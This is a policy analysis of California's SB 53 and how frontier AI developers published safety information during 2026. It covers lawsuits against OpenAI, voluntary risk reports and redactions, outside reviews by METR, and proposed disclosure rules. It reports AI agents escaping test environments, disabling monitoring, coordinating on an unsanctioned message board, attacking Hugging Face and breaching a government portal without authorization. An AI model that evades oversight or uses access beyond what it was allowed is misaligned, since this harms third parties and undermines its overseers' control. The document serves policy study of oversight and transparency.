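The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

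OpenAI denied breaking the law, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the system card had clarified it. OpenAI believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

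The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that helped sponsor SB 53, found the wording unambiguous. Gallagher, whose article presents the Midas Project's side, adds that OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on a later page that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

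The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, but the allegation shows how a company's own documents can expose it to such a claim. Critics could make the allegation because OpenAI had published a threshold, announced that the model had reached it and described the safeguards it used. A company with a vaguer framework or a shorter system card would have given critics less to compare.

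The ambiguity also gave OpenAI a defense. If that defense succeeds, other companies may conclude that unclear wording is useful. If OpenAI were penalized instead, they might decide to write clearer frameworks, or ones that promise less. Either change would make a similar dispute less likely, but only clearer wording would benefit readers.

A dispute involving Google shows how hard vague commitments are to enforce. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a model update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later said it had carried out additional ones. The framework sets no threshold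 for a material increase, so outsiders could not easily prove a breach.

A precise limit is easier to check than a vague one. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Anyone could see the conflict by comparing the two numbers. Under SB 53, the same conflict could also bring a penalty, which gives a company a reason either to follow such a limit or to leave it out of its framework.

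The risk of liability could affect what companies find as well as what they publish. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that its strict commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to it. The pressure came from the disadvantage of slowing down while competitors continued, not from SB 53, but a law that enforces such commitments could add to it. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping voluntary promises out of the legally binding framework, as Anthropic did by writing a separate compliance document.

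### California's suit against OpenAI

A larger dispute began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, and Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "critical", the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's framework. The framework requires specific safeguards before OpenAI can continue developing such a model. Continuing without them could have been another breach of SB 53.

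California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. In the announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office said it was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with state law. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The suit relies on laws that are older and broader than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices by any business, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are interferences with rights that a community shares. The caption does not cite SB 53. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, divides the claims into deceptive statements about safety,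 unfair acts such as developing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and a nuisance created by the agents' attacks.

Bonta may have had practical reasons to use these laws. They let him ask a court to change how OpenAI tests its models and to make it give up profits. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so it might not cover general claims about secure testing. The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A defendant would need 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53, but a court might find many violations.

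In its complaint, California calls OpenAI's reassurances misleading and uses the company's admissions as evidence. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while knowingly leaving out safeguards and missing signs that agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

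He also accused the company of saying too little. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including detailed technical and independent reports.

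If the figures are right, most of the incidents remained unpublished. Fear of liability is one possible reason, but OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its reputation, hide security weaknesses or finish investigating. The company still published some findings after it received the subpoena, including the report on disabled monitoring in October and the research on supervision in November. Hugging Face had discovered the original attack, so OpenAI may have had little choice about discussing it, but these later reports revealed new problems.

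A second suit shows that other plaintiffs can still sue companies despite SB 53's limit on who can enforce it. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk to argue that they know their products are dangerous. One warning, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, is that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Securities law requires companies to disclose their main risks to investors, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted a risk it considered important. Many of the other quotations come from interviews and essays, some more than ten years old, in which executives chose to discuss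 the danger.

*California v. OpenAI*, a blog post from the compliance business Digital Compliance Bureau, advises companies to treat public descriptions of their safeguards as claims that a regulator could check against internal records. It recommends reviewing those claims before release rather than publishing fewer of them. One vendor's advice is weak evidence of what AI developers will do, and review could make their statements more accurate or just shorter.

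Both suits were only weeks old in early December 2026, and neither can isolate the effect of SB 53, since California could have brought similar claims without it. Researchers would have to compare statements that the law makes riskier with statements that it does not. If SB 53 is making companies less candid, firm promises should disappear from their frameworks sooner than from policies outside them, and claims about catastrophic risk should become vaguer than claims about ordinary product safety. If both kinds of statement become vaguer at the same rate after November 2026, the lawsuits under older laws would be a more likely cause.

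## What have frontier developers published beyond the law since 2026?

Since January 2026, the largest developers have published a good deal that no law required. Anthropic now issues regular reports on the risk from its models, including models it uses only internally. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models escaped from tests. But Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence behind its conclusions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have separated their legal commitments from their voluntary ones.

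| What the law requires | Main examples |
|---|---|
| Publication | Safety frameworks; summaries of risk assessments for new models |
| Confidential filing, but the company publishes anyway | Anthropic's assessments of risk from its internal models |
| Nothing, and the company publishes | Separate voluntary safety policies; outside reviews; accounts of lesser incidents |
| Nothing, and companies no longer publish | The computing power used to train a model |

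### Two documents instead of one

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework as the document the law requires. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) took a similar approach on 28 May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework.

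OpenAI wrote its new *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several laws. The document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. It has three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for biological and other weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches the top cyber tier, for example, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as covert influence operations. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a tier, so outsiders would struggle to prove a decision wrong.

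SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its framework, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the Preparedness Framework and began more than three months before OpenAI published its separate legal document. If a similar dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that the Preparedness Framework is no longer its framework under SB 53. Critics could reply that OpenAI says the two documents "together describe" its practices. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

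Companies may write more ambitious voluntary policies if they face no penalty for breaking them, but they can also abandon those policies more easily. When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly giving up their transparency practices, but the law protects only the practices it requires.

A developer's compliance framework can keep covering subjects that its voluntary policy drops. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy without explaining why. The compliance framework Anthropic had published two months earlier covers all of these subjects.

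Google seems to have kept a single document, its *Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, describes the version published on 17 April 2026. Google's framework lists Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework among its references, so Google evidently knew that a separate compliance document was an option.

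The April update added stricter security against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than governments, and a lower set of capability levels so that Google responds to some risks before they become severe. Google made these promises in a document that probably has legal force, which counts against the idea that SB 53's penalties have made every company promise less. But some of the promises would be hard to enforce. One new level applies when a model might be stealthy enough that serious damage to human control "cannot be ruled out", but the framework does not specify which tests would show this. Google also says it may consult outside parties "as needed", but does not explain when.

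Meta makes more specific promises about what it will publish. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* promises a preparedness report with each frontier release, covering test methods, the time and resources spent on testing, and any bad behavior that training encouraged, such as scheming. SB 53 requires only summaries. If this is Meta's framework under the law, Meta has bound itself to publish details it could have left voluntary. Meta is less open about internal use, for which it plans to give summaries of its risk assessments to the "relevant authorities", much as SB 53 requires.

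xAI (2025) updated its framework in December 2025, just before the law took effect, under the title Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. That is almost exactly the statute's own term.

### Fewer promises and more reports at Anthropic

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, dropping an implied promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. It had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed it to relax those safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

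Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protecting model weights from theft by governments is now only a recommendation. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks.

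In place of these commitments, Anthropic promised two new kinds of publication. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them.

The second is a risk report every three to six months. A system card describes a single new model, while a risk report assesses the overall risk from Anthropic's models together. It has to cover:

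- the threats Anthropic considered and the evidence about each model
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it
- noteworthy cases in which its practices departed from those in the previous report

The reports cover every public model and any internal model that Anthropic thinks poses significant additional risk. At a minimum, this includes internal models that do large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of such a model within 30 days of deciding that it qualifies.

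Williams and Freund note that this information seems broadly consistent with what companies must give California and the EU in confidence. Anthropic therefore publishes assessments that it could have sent only to officials. It may do so partly because publishing takes less extra work when it has to assess these risks for the state anyway. But Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage by its models in October 2025, before that duty took effect, so the duty cannot be the only reason.

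Williams and Freund see the reports partly as compensation for the weaker commitments. They initially criticized the new policy but came to view it more favorably, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. A study that counted only disclosures would record Anthropic's new policy as a clear improvement and miss the weaker commitments.

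There is little reason to blame SB 53 for the dropped promise, which Anthropic attributes to competition. Having a separate compliance framework also made little legal difference, because SB 53 lets developers weaken those frameworks too, as long as they publish and justify the change.

Anthropic decides what to redact from the public version of a risk report. Its policy lets it withhold trade secrets, private information, anything that could help someone cause harm, and anything the law or a contract prevents it from sharing. The policy requires an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are so extensive that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic judges whether each condition holds, but many of its employees receive the unredacted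 reports and can object.

### What the risk reports revealed

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) devotes about 60 pages to whether the company's models might act against its intentions in high-stakes settings. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, discusses their limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Readers can dispute each step, which they could not do if the report gave only its conclusion.

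Some of what Anthropic disclosed was unfavorable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low in February to low in August. Anthropic also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release.

The headline refers to filters meant to stop models from helping someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 it did not run them on the platforms where outside workers rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access without the filters and generated around 133 million exchanges.

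In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi discusses further admissions in the August report. Anthropic admitted that in one case unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, and that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run.

Fear of liability should discourage specific admissions of failure like these more than any other statements. Anthropic disclosed the gap in the filters even though it lasted three months after SB 53 took effect, and disclosing it could have invited questions about whether the company had followed its legal framework. Leaving it out would have carried risks too, because Anthropic's policy already committed it to reporting changes in its safeguards and many employees would see the unredacted report.

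### What outside reviewers saw and the public did not

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026 and could read passages that Anthropic withheld from the public. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The public version left out five passages, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions.

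In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) published a review of part of the report in May. It agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. The report was voluntary and detailed, but it gave weak reasons for a conclusion that was probably right.

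Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither, so the public learned that the withheld examples were unfavorable, though not what they were.

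METR had far more access for two further documents, which it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers whether those conclusions depended on redacted material, and it included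 a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

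The public sentence may have been literally true, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR found this because it had read the private version. Comparing successive published reports would not have revealed it.

Competition explains these redactions better than legal liability does. Anthropic said it wanted to keep information from other developers, and it let METR publish conclusions that reflected badly on Anthropic's report. But outside review cannot fully replace published evidence. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached different conclusions.

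Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an outside pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It examined whether AI agents used inside the companies could act against their developers' wishes. SB 53 requires only a confidential summary of such risks. METR said the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the report.

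### Incidents below the reporting threshold

OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face although California's rules did not require it to, according to a Politico report that Constantin (2026) cites in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Even if SB 53 had covered the incident, OpenAI would have had to report it only to the state, in confidence.

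Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests and, on 30 July, described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

The first search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered this in August while collecting material to share with METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other incident as serious. Involving an outside evaluator therefore made the public account more complete,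 though by accident.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Most happened in May or June, so the public often learned of them months later.

One delay caused a diplomatic problem. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI may have discovered the breach late, as Anthropic did with its January incident, or it may have known and waited, which would reflect much worse on its candor.

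The 19 cases also look less impressive beside the more than 80 incidents OpenAI reportedly acknowledged to California's investigators. The state had to use its power to demand documents to find out how many were unpublished.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major developer to request changes to the law. The proposal would require developers to monitor such models for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This duty would also bind OpenAI's competitors, and a company that has already had to explain an embarrassing incident loses less from it than one that has not.

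### System cards and training compute

Meta provides the clearest contrast between a model released before January 2026 and one released after. It released Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report. For its 2026 model Muse Spark, it published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, loss of control, and the evidence behind the decision to launch. The report also covers the model's general behavior and content safety, which fall outside Meta's framework for catastrophic risk.

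The risk summaries in Meta's report are mandatory, while the material on behavior and content safety is voluntary. Meta published more of both, as the theory of complements predicts. But Muse Spark was a new line of models, and Meta may have changed its practice for commercial reasons. One company's improvement also does not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic, which already published detailed system cards, have made theirs vaguer.

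Developers used to disclose training compute, the total computing power used to train a model, but most of the largest now keep it secret. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4, citing competition and safety in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

The EU's AI Act requires developers to record how much computing power they use for training and give the figure to the AI Office on request. Anthropic bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from revealing a model's "architecture, cost, or size".

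If a company acknowledges that SB 53 covers a model, readers learn only that training took more than 10²⁶ operations. But OpenAI stopped publishing its training compute figures years before the law, so the law did not crowd them out. It is harder to find clear examples of safety information that a company published in 2025 and stopped publishing after January 2026, though disclosures could have become less informative without anyone noticing.

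### Developers below the thresholds

There is little evidence that SB 53 has led smaller developers to publish more or less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve developers that had published safety policies by late 2025. They included Magic and Cohere, which are much smaller than Google or Meta and probably fell below at least one of SB 53's thresholds when the law took effect.

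In early 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies that had ever adopted a policy, including Anthropic, so smaller developers had not rushed to copy the legal format in the law's first months. The count doesn't rule out crowding out, because it would still include a company that had stopped updating its policy or publishing test results.

The German research suggests that smaller developers would cut back on information about capabilities before information about their safeguards. Testing this would require comparing the documents these companies released alongside similar models before and after January 2026.

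### Could the laws explain the changes?

Several other events could have prompted the same disclosures.

| Disclosure | How the laws could have contributed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports, from February 2026 | It had to prepare similar assessments for the state | Compensation for weaker commitments; earlier voluntary practice |
| Meta's report on Muse Spark | Part of the content became mandatory | A new line of models; criticism of earlier releases |
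| Accounts of escaped agents, July to September | Little, since the incident rules did not apply | Hugging Face found the attack; each company's account put pressure on the others |
| OpenAI's further cases, by October | Little | Press attention; the attorney general's investigation |

The timing of the incident reports suggests that public pressure prompted them. OpenAI had little choice about discussing an attack that the victim had discovered, and once it had described its agents' behavior, journalists were bound to ask its competitors whether the same had happened to them. But Anthropic disclosed more than it needed to answer that question when it gave the exact scale of its later search and admitted that its first search had missed an incident.

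The attorney general's subpoena arrived at the end of September, so it could have encouraged OpenAI to publish further cases in October before the state did, but it cannot explain the accounts from July and August. California has since used OpenAI's admissions against it in court, which gives every developer a reason to be more cautious.

Developers may also publish to influence the next law. Anthropic has proposed a federal requirement to publish frameworks and system cards, and its own documents help show lawmakers that such a rule is workable. A company that wants stricter rules for everyone has a reason to publish evidence of danger, while one that hopes to avoid them has a reason to show that voluntary disclosure is working. Both motives can produce the same report, so readers cannot infer a company's motive from the fact that it published.

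Before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the company also had to describe its business and main risks in a filing with the SEC. Investors can sue over material errors or omissions in such a filing. The safe harbor for forecasts in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic had to be especially careful about predictions.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended version of the filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". METR had published its assessment five days earlier. Anthropic may have made the statement because of METR's findings, because securities lawyers thought investors needed to know, or because its own estimate had changed. SB 53 is a less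 likely cause, since the threshold is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

The listing is a poor explanation for Anthropic's first risk report, which the company published nine months earlier. It could have more effect on later reports, because Anthropic's executives must now consider shareholders as well as the attorney general when they describe a danger, and a frank report could lower the share price. If Anthropic's reports become less candid in 2027, researchers will have to consider both the listing and the disclosure laws as possible causes.

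With only a handful of companies and no comparison group, researchers cannot determine what the laws caused. SB 53 began to apply to the largest American developers on the same day, and the developers it doesn't cover differ from them in size, products and public attention. Anthropic also accounts for so much of the voluntary material that if it stopped publishing risk reports, voluntary disclosure would appear to collapse across the industry, even if every other developer had changed nothing.

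## How can a disclosure law keep companies publishing more than the minimum?

A law can encourage companies to publish more than the minimum by making extra disclosure more beneficial or less burdensome for them. Lawmakers can do this in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

### Specific facts, with room for more

A disclosure law should require facts that help readers make a particular judgment. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that laws on training data often fail to do this, a problem it calls the specification gap. California's AB 2013, for example, makes developers post high-level summaries of their training data. A summary can tell people that the data include personal information, but to learn whether theirs is included, they would need a way to check whether a particular document is in the dataset.

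Safety summaries can have the same gap. If a company writes that it assessed cyber risk and found it acceptable, readers cannot compare its model with anyone else's. A frontier AI rule could instead require a few facts about every test that supported a release decision:

- the name and version of the test, and who ran it
- the number of tasks and the score
- the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards
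- whether the model's safeguards were on during the test

Companies would still choose their own tests but report them in a common format, much as factories report toxic releases in pounds. A free-text section could hold evidence that doesn't fit the format. Detailed requirements also reduce the danger of crowding out, because companies can't drop details that the law requires.

The main drawback is that requirements go out of date. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest reporting scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming. But they note that the best models may already be close to the top of both scales, where scores give little information. Companies may also train their models to do well on any test named in a law. A law that specifies what to report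 about each test, without naming the tests, should last longer.

### Independent checks

Companies gain more from a voluntary claim if readers believe it. Audited accounts seem to make voluntary profit forecasts more believable, and outside evaluators could do the same for claims about AI safety. Evaluators can also find problems that no reader of a public report could. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

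California has started to build the necessary institutions. SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes legislation Governor Newsom signed that month as a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, which will review models for safety risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. An expert quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive said safety audits work best against a defined standard. SB 53 doesn't set one, because it lets companies choose their own thresholds.

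Evaluators who depend on developers for income may hesitate to criticize them. The state could limit this conflict of interest by assigning evaluators and paying them from fees on all large developers. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

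A rule could require a yearly check of every large frontier developer and let each company submit voluntary claims to the same evaluator. The published report would list the claims the evaluator had checked. Companies should still be allowed to make unchecked claims, because a required audit can discourage them from reporting good news, as it did under the conflict-minerals rule.

### A narrow safe harbor

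A court would decide whether a statement met SB 53's good-faith exception only after the company had published it, so the company cannot be sure of protection beforehand. A safe harbor with clear conditions would let the company's lawyers check in advance whether a statement is protected. American technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress limited their liability for them in 1995, which suggests that such protection can encourage disclosure.

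A safe harbor for every honest statement can also protect misleading ones. Suppose a company tests a monitoring system in ten ways, and the system catches between 50 and 90 percent of simulated sabotage attempts, with an average of 70 percent. If the company published only the 90 percent result, readers would overestimate the system's average catch rate by 20 percentage points. The safe harbor would still protect the company, because the figure is accurate and the staff who measured it believe it.

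Misleading claims also hurt careful companies. Suppose that without a safe harbor, 40 careful developers and five careless ones publish claims about their safeguards, so 89 percent of the claims are reliable. A broad safe harbor raises the numbers to 60 careful developers and 30 careless ones. Twice as many companies now publish, but only 67 percent of the claims are reliable. Careful developers get less credit for their claims, and some may stop publishing them.

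A narrower safe harbor could protect a statement only if:

- the law does not require it, and the company labels it as voluntary
- it reports a test or an incident instead of giving a general assurance
- it states how many similar tests the company ran and gives the range of results
- the company corrects it within 30 days of learning that it was wrong

The company in the example would then have to publish the whole range or give up the protection. Companies could still be punished for deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and for the conduct their statements describe. If a company admitted to switching off its safety filters, it could be penalized for breaking its own framework, but not for an honest error in its account.

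The safe harbor needs independent checks to work, because nobody outside the company can confirm how many tests it ran unless an evaluator sees the records. To reassure companies, it would also have to cover laws other than SB 53, because California sued OpenAI under older laws. The legislature could extend it to all of the state's own lawsuits over voluntary statements. Extending it to lawsuits by people whom a model has harmed would be harder to defend, because those people might lose some of their best evidence.

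### Labels for voluntary reports

A rule could require companies to mark each section of a system card as mandatory or voluntary, which would help them get credit for the voluntary parts. Marking sections would take little work, and it would help researchers tell whether voluntary disclosure had really fallen or had only been relabeled as mandatory.

Incident reports need a similar distinction. SB 53 encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, and the state's reporting system must accept reports from the public. But the law has no category for a frontier model's near misses. The state could add one and make clear which incidents belong in it. Companies that reported minor cyber incidents to the SEC often used the mandatory category until an official pointed them to the voluntary one.

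Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report safety problems voluntarily to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI, because there are so few large developers that a detailed report might reveal which one was involved. AI companies could instead choose between reporting confidentially and publishing a report under their own name, though only the published report would count as voluntary transparency.

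Labels could also help companies avoid their commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI already keep voluntary policies alongside the frameworks that are enforceable under SB 53, and a company could move a firm promise from the binding document to the voluntary one. A rule could require companies to list any promise they move and state that it is no longer legally enforceable.

### Publication by default

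SB 53 doesn't require companies to explain why the public can't read their summaries of internal-use risk. A law could instead make every required report public, except for passages the company redacts with an explanation. When companies redacted contracts filed with the SEC, they tended to volunteer more information in summary form, so allowing redactions need not stop companies from disclosing information voluntarily.

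SB 53 does not provide for routine review of redactions. A rule could require an evaluator to read the full text and tell readers whether the redacted passages would change the conclusions, as METR has done for Anthropic's reports. Redactions could also expire after a year unless the company justified them again, since trade secrets in AI can lose their value quickly.

The main risk is that companies will investigate less if they expect to have to publish whatever they find. Charnock and colleagues raise this concern about internal governance. A rule could reduce the risk by requiring companies to carry out the assessment and send the full version to the state at once, while letting them wait a few months before publishing the public version. The delay would give them time to fix a security weakness before describing it publicly.

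### Scores that reward more than a pass

If a state reports only whether companies comply, a company that goes far beyond the minimum looks no better than one that barely meets it. An earlier version of SB 813 addressed this problem. It would have created a commission to set both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum, according to a California Assembly analysis.

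An advanced label for companies that disclose more than the law requires gives them a reason to do more, but only near the label's threshold. Suppose a company can earn up to 100 points for disclosure, the legal minimum is worth 60, and the label requires 90. A company with 70 points would need 20 more to gain anything, so it might not try. One with 95 could drop five points' worth of disclosure and keep the label. Publishing each company's score would reward every improvement, although the difference between 71 and 73 might mean very little.

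Rankings based on the Toxics Release Inventory put pressure on polluters, but the largest AI developers have settled for middling scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a ranking alone may not push companies to seek high scores. California could add a financial reward by giving some weight to the score when it buys AI services.

A disclosure's score should depend on how specific and checkable it is, so that a company doesn't lose points for reporting an alarming result. Companies might still pad their reports to earn points, and they would lobby any public office that scored them. Outside researchers could do the scoring instead, particularly if other states copied Illinois in requiring machine-readable risk summaries.

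### Raising the minimum without punishing the leaders

A fixed minimum falls behind as companies learn to test their models better, so a law needs some way to raise it. But if lawmakers raise it by requiring what companies already publish voluntarily, companies may publish less. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, a factory that beat its production target often received a higher one the next year, so managers had reason to produce less than they could.

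Suppose a detailed report on deception tests costs a developer 3 units a year to publish. While publishing is voluntary, the report earns the developer 5 units a year in public trust, because few competitors publish one. Once everyone has to publish, it earns only 1. The developer's net gain of 2 a year becomes a net loss of 2 a year under the rule. The report may become compulsory after a single review at the end of the second year, and the developer weighs its gains and losses over ten years.

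| Developer's choice | If the report becomes compulsory | If it stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Publish from the start | (2 × 2) − (8 × 2) = −12 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Publish only if required | −(8 × 2) = −16 | 0 |

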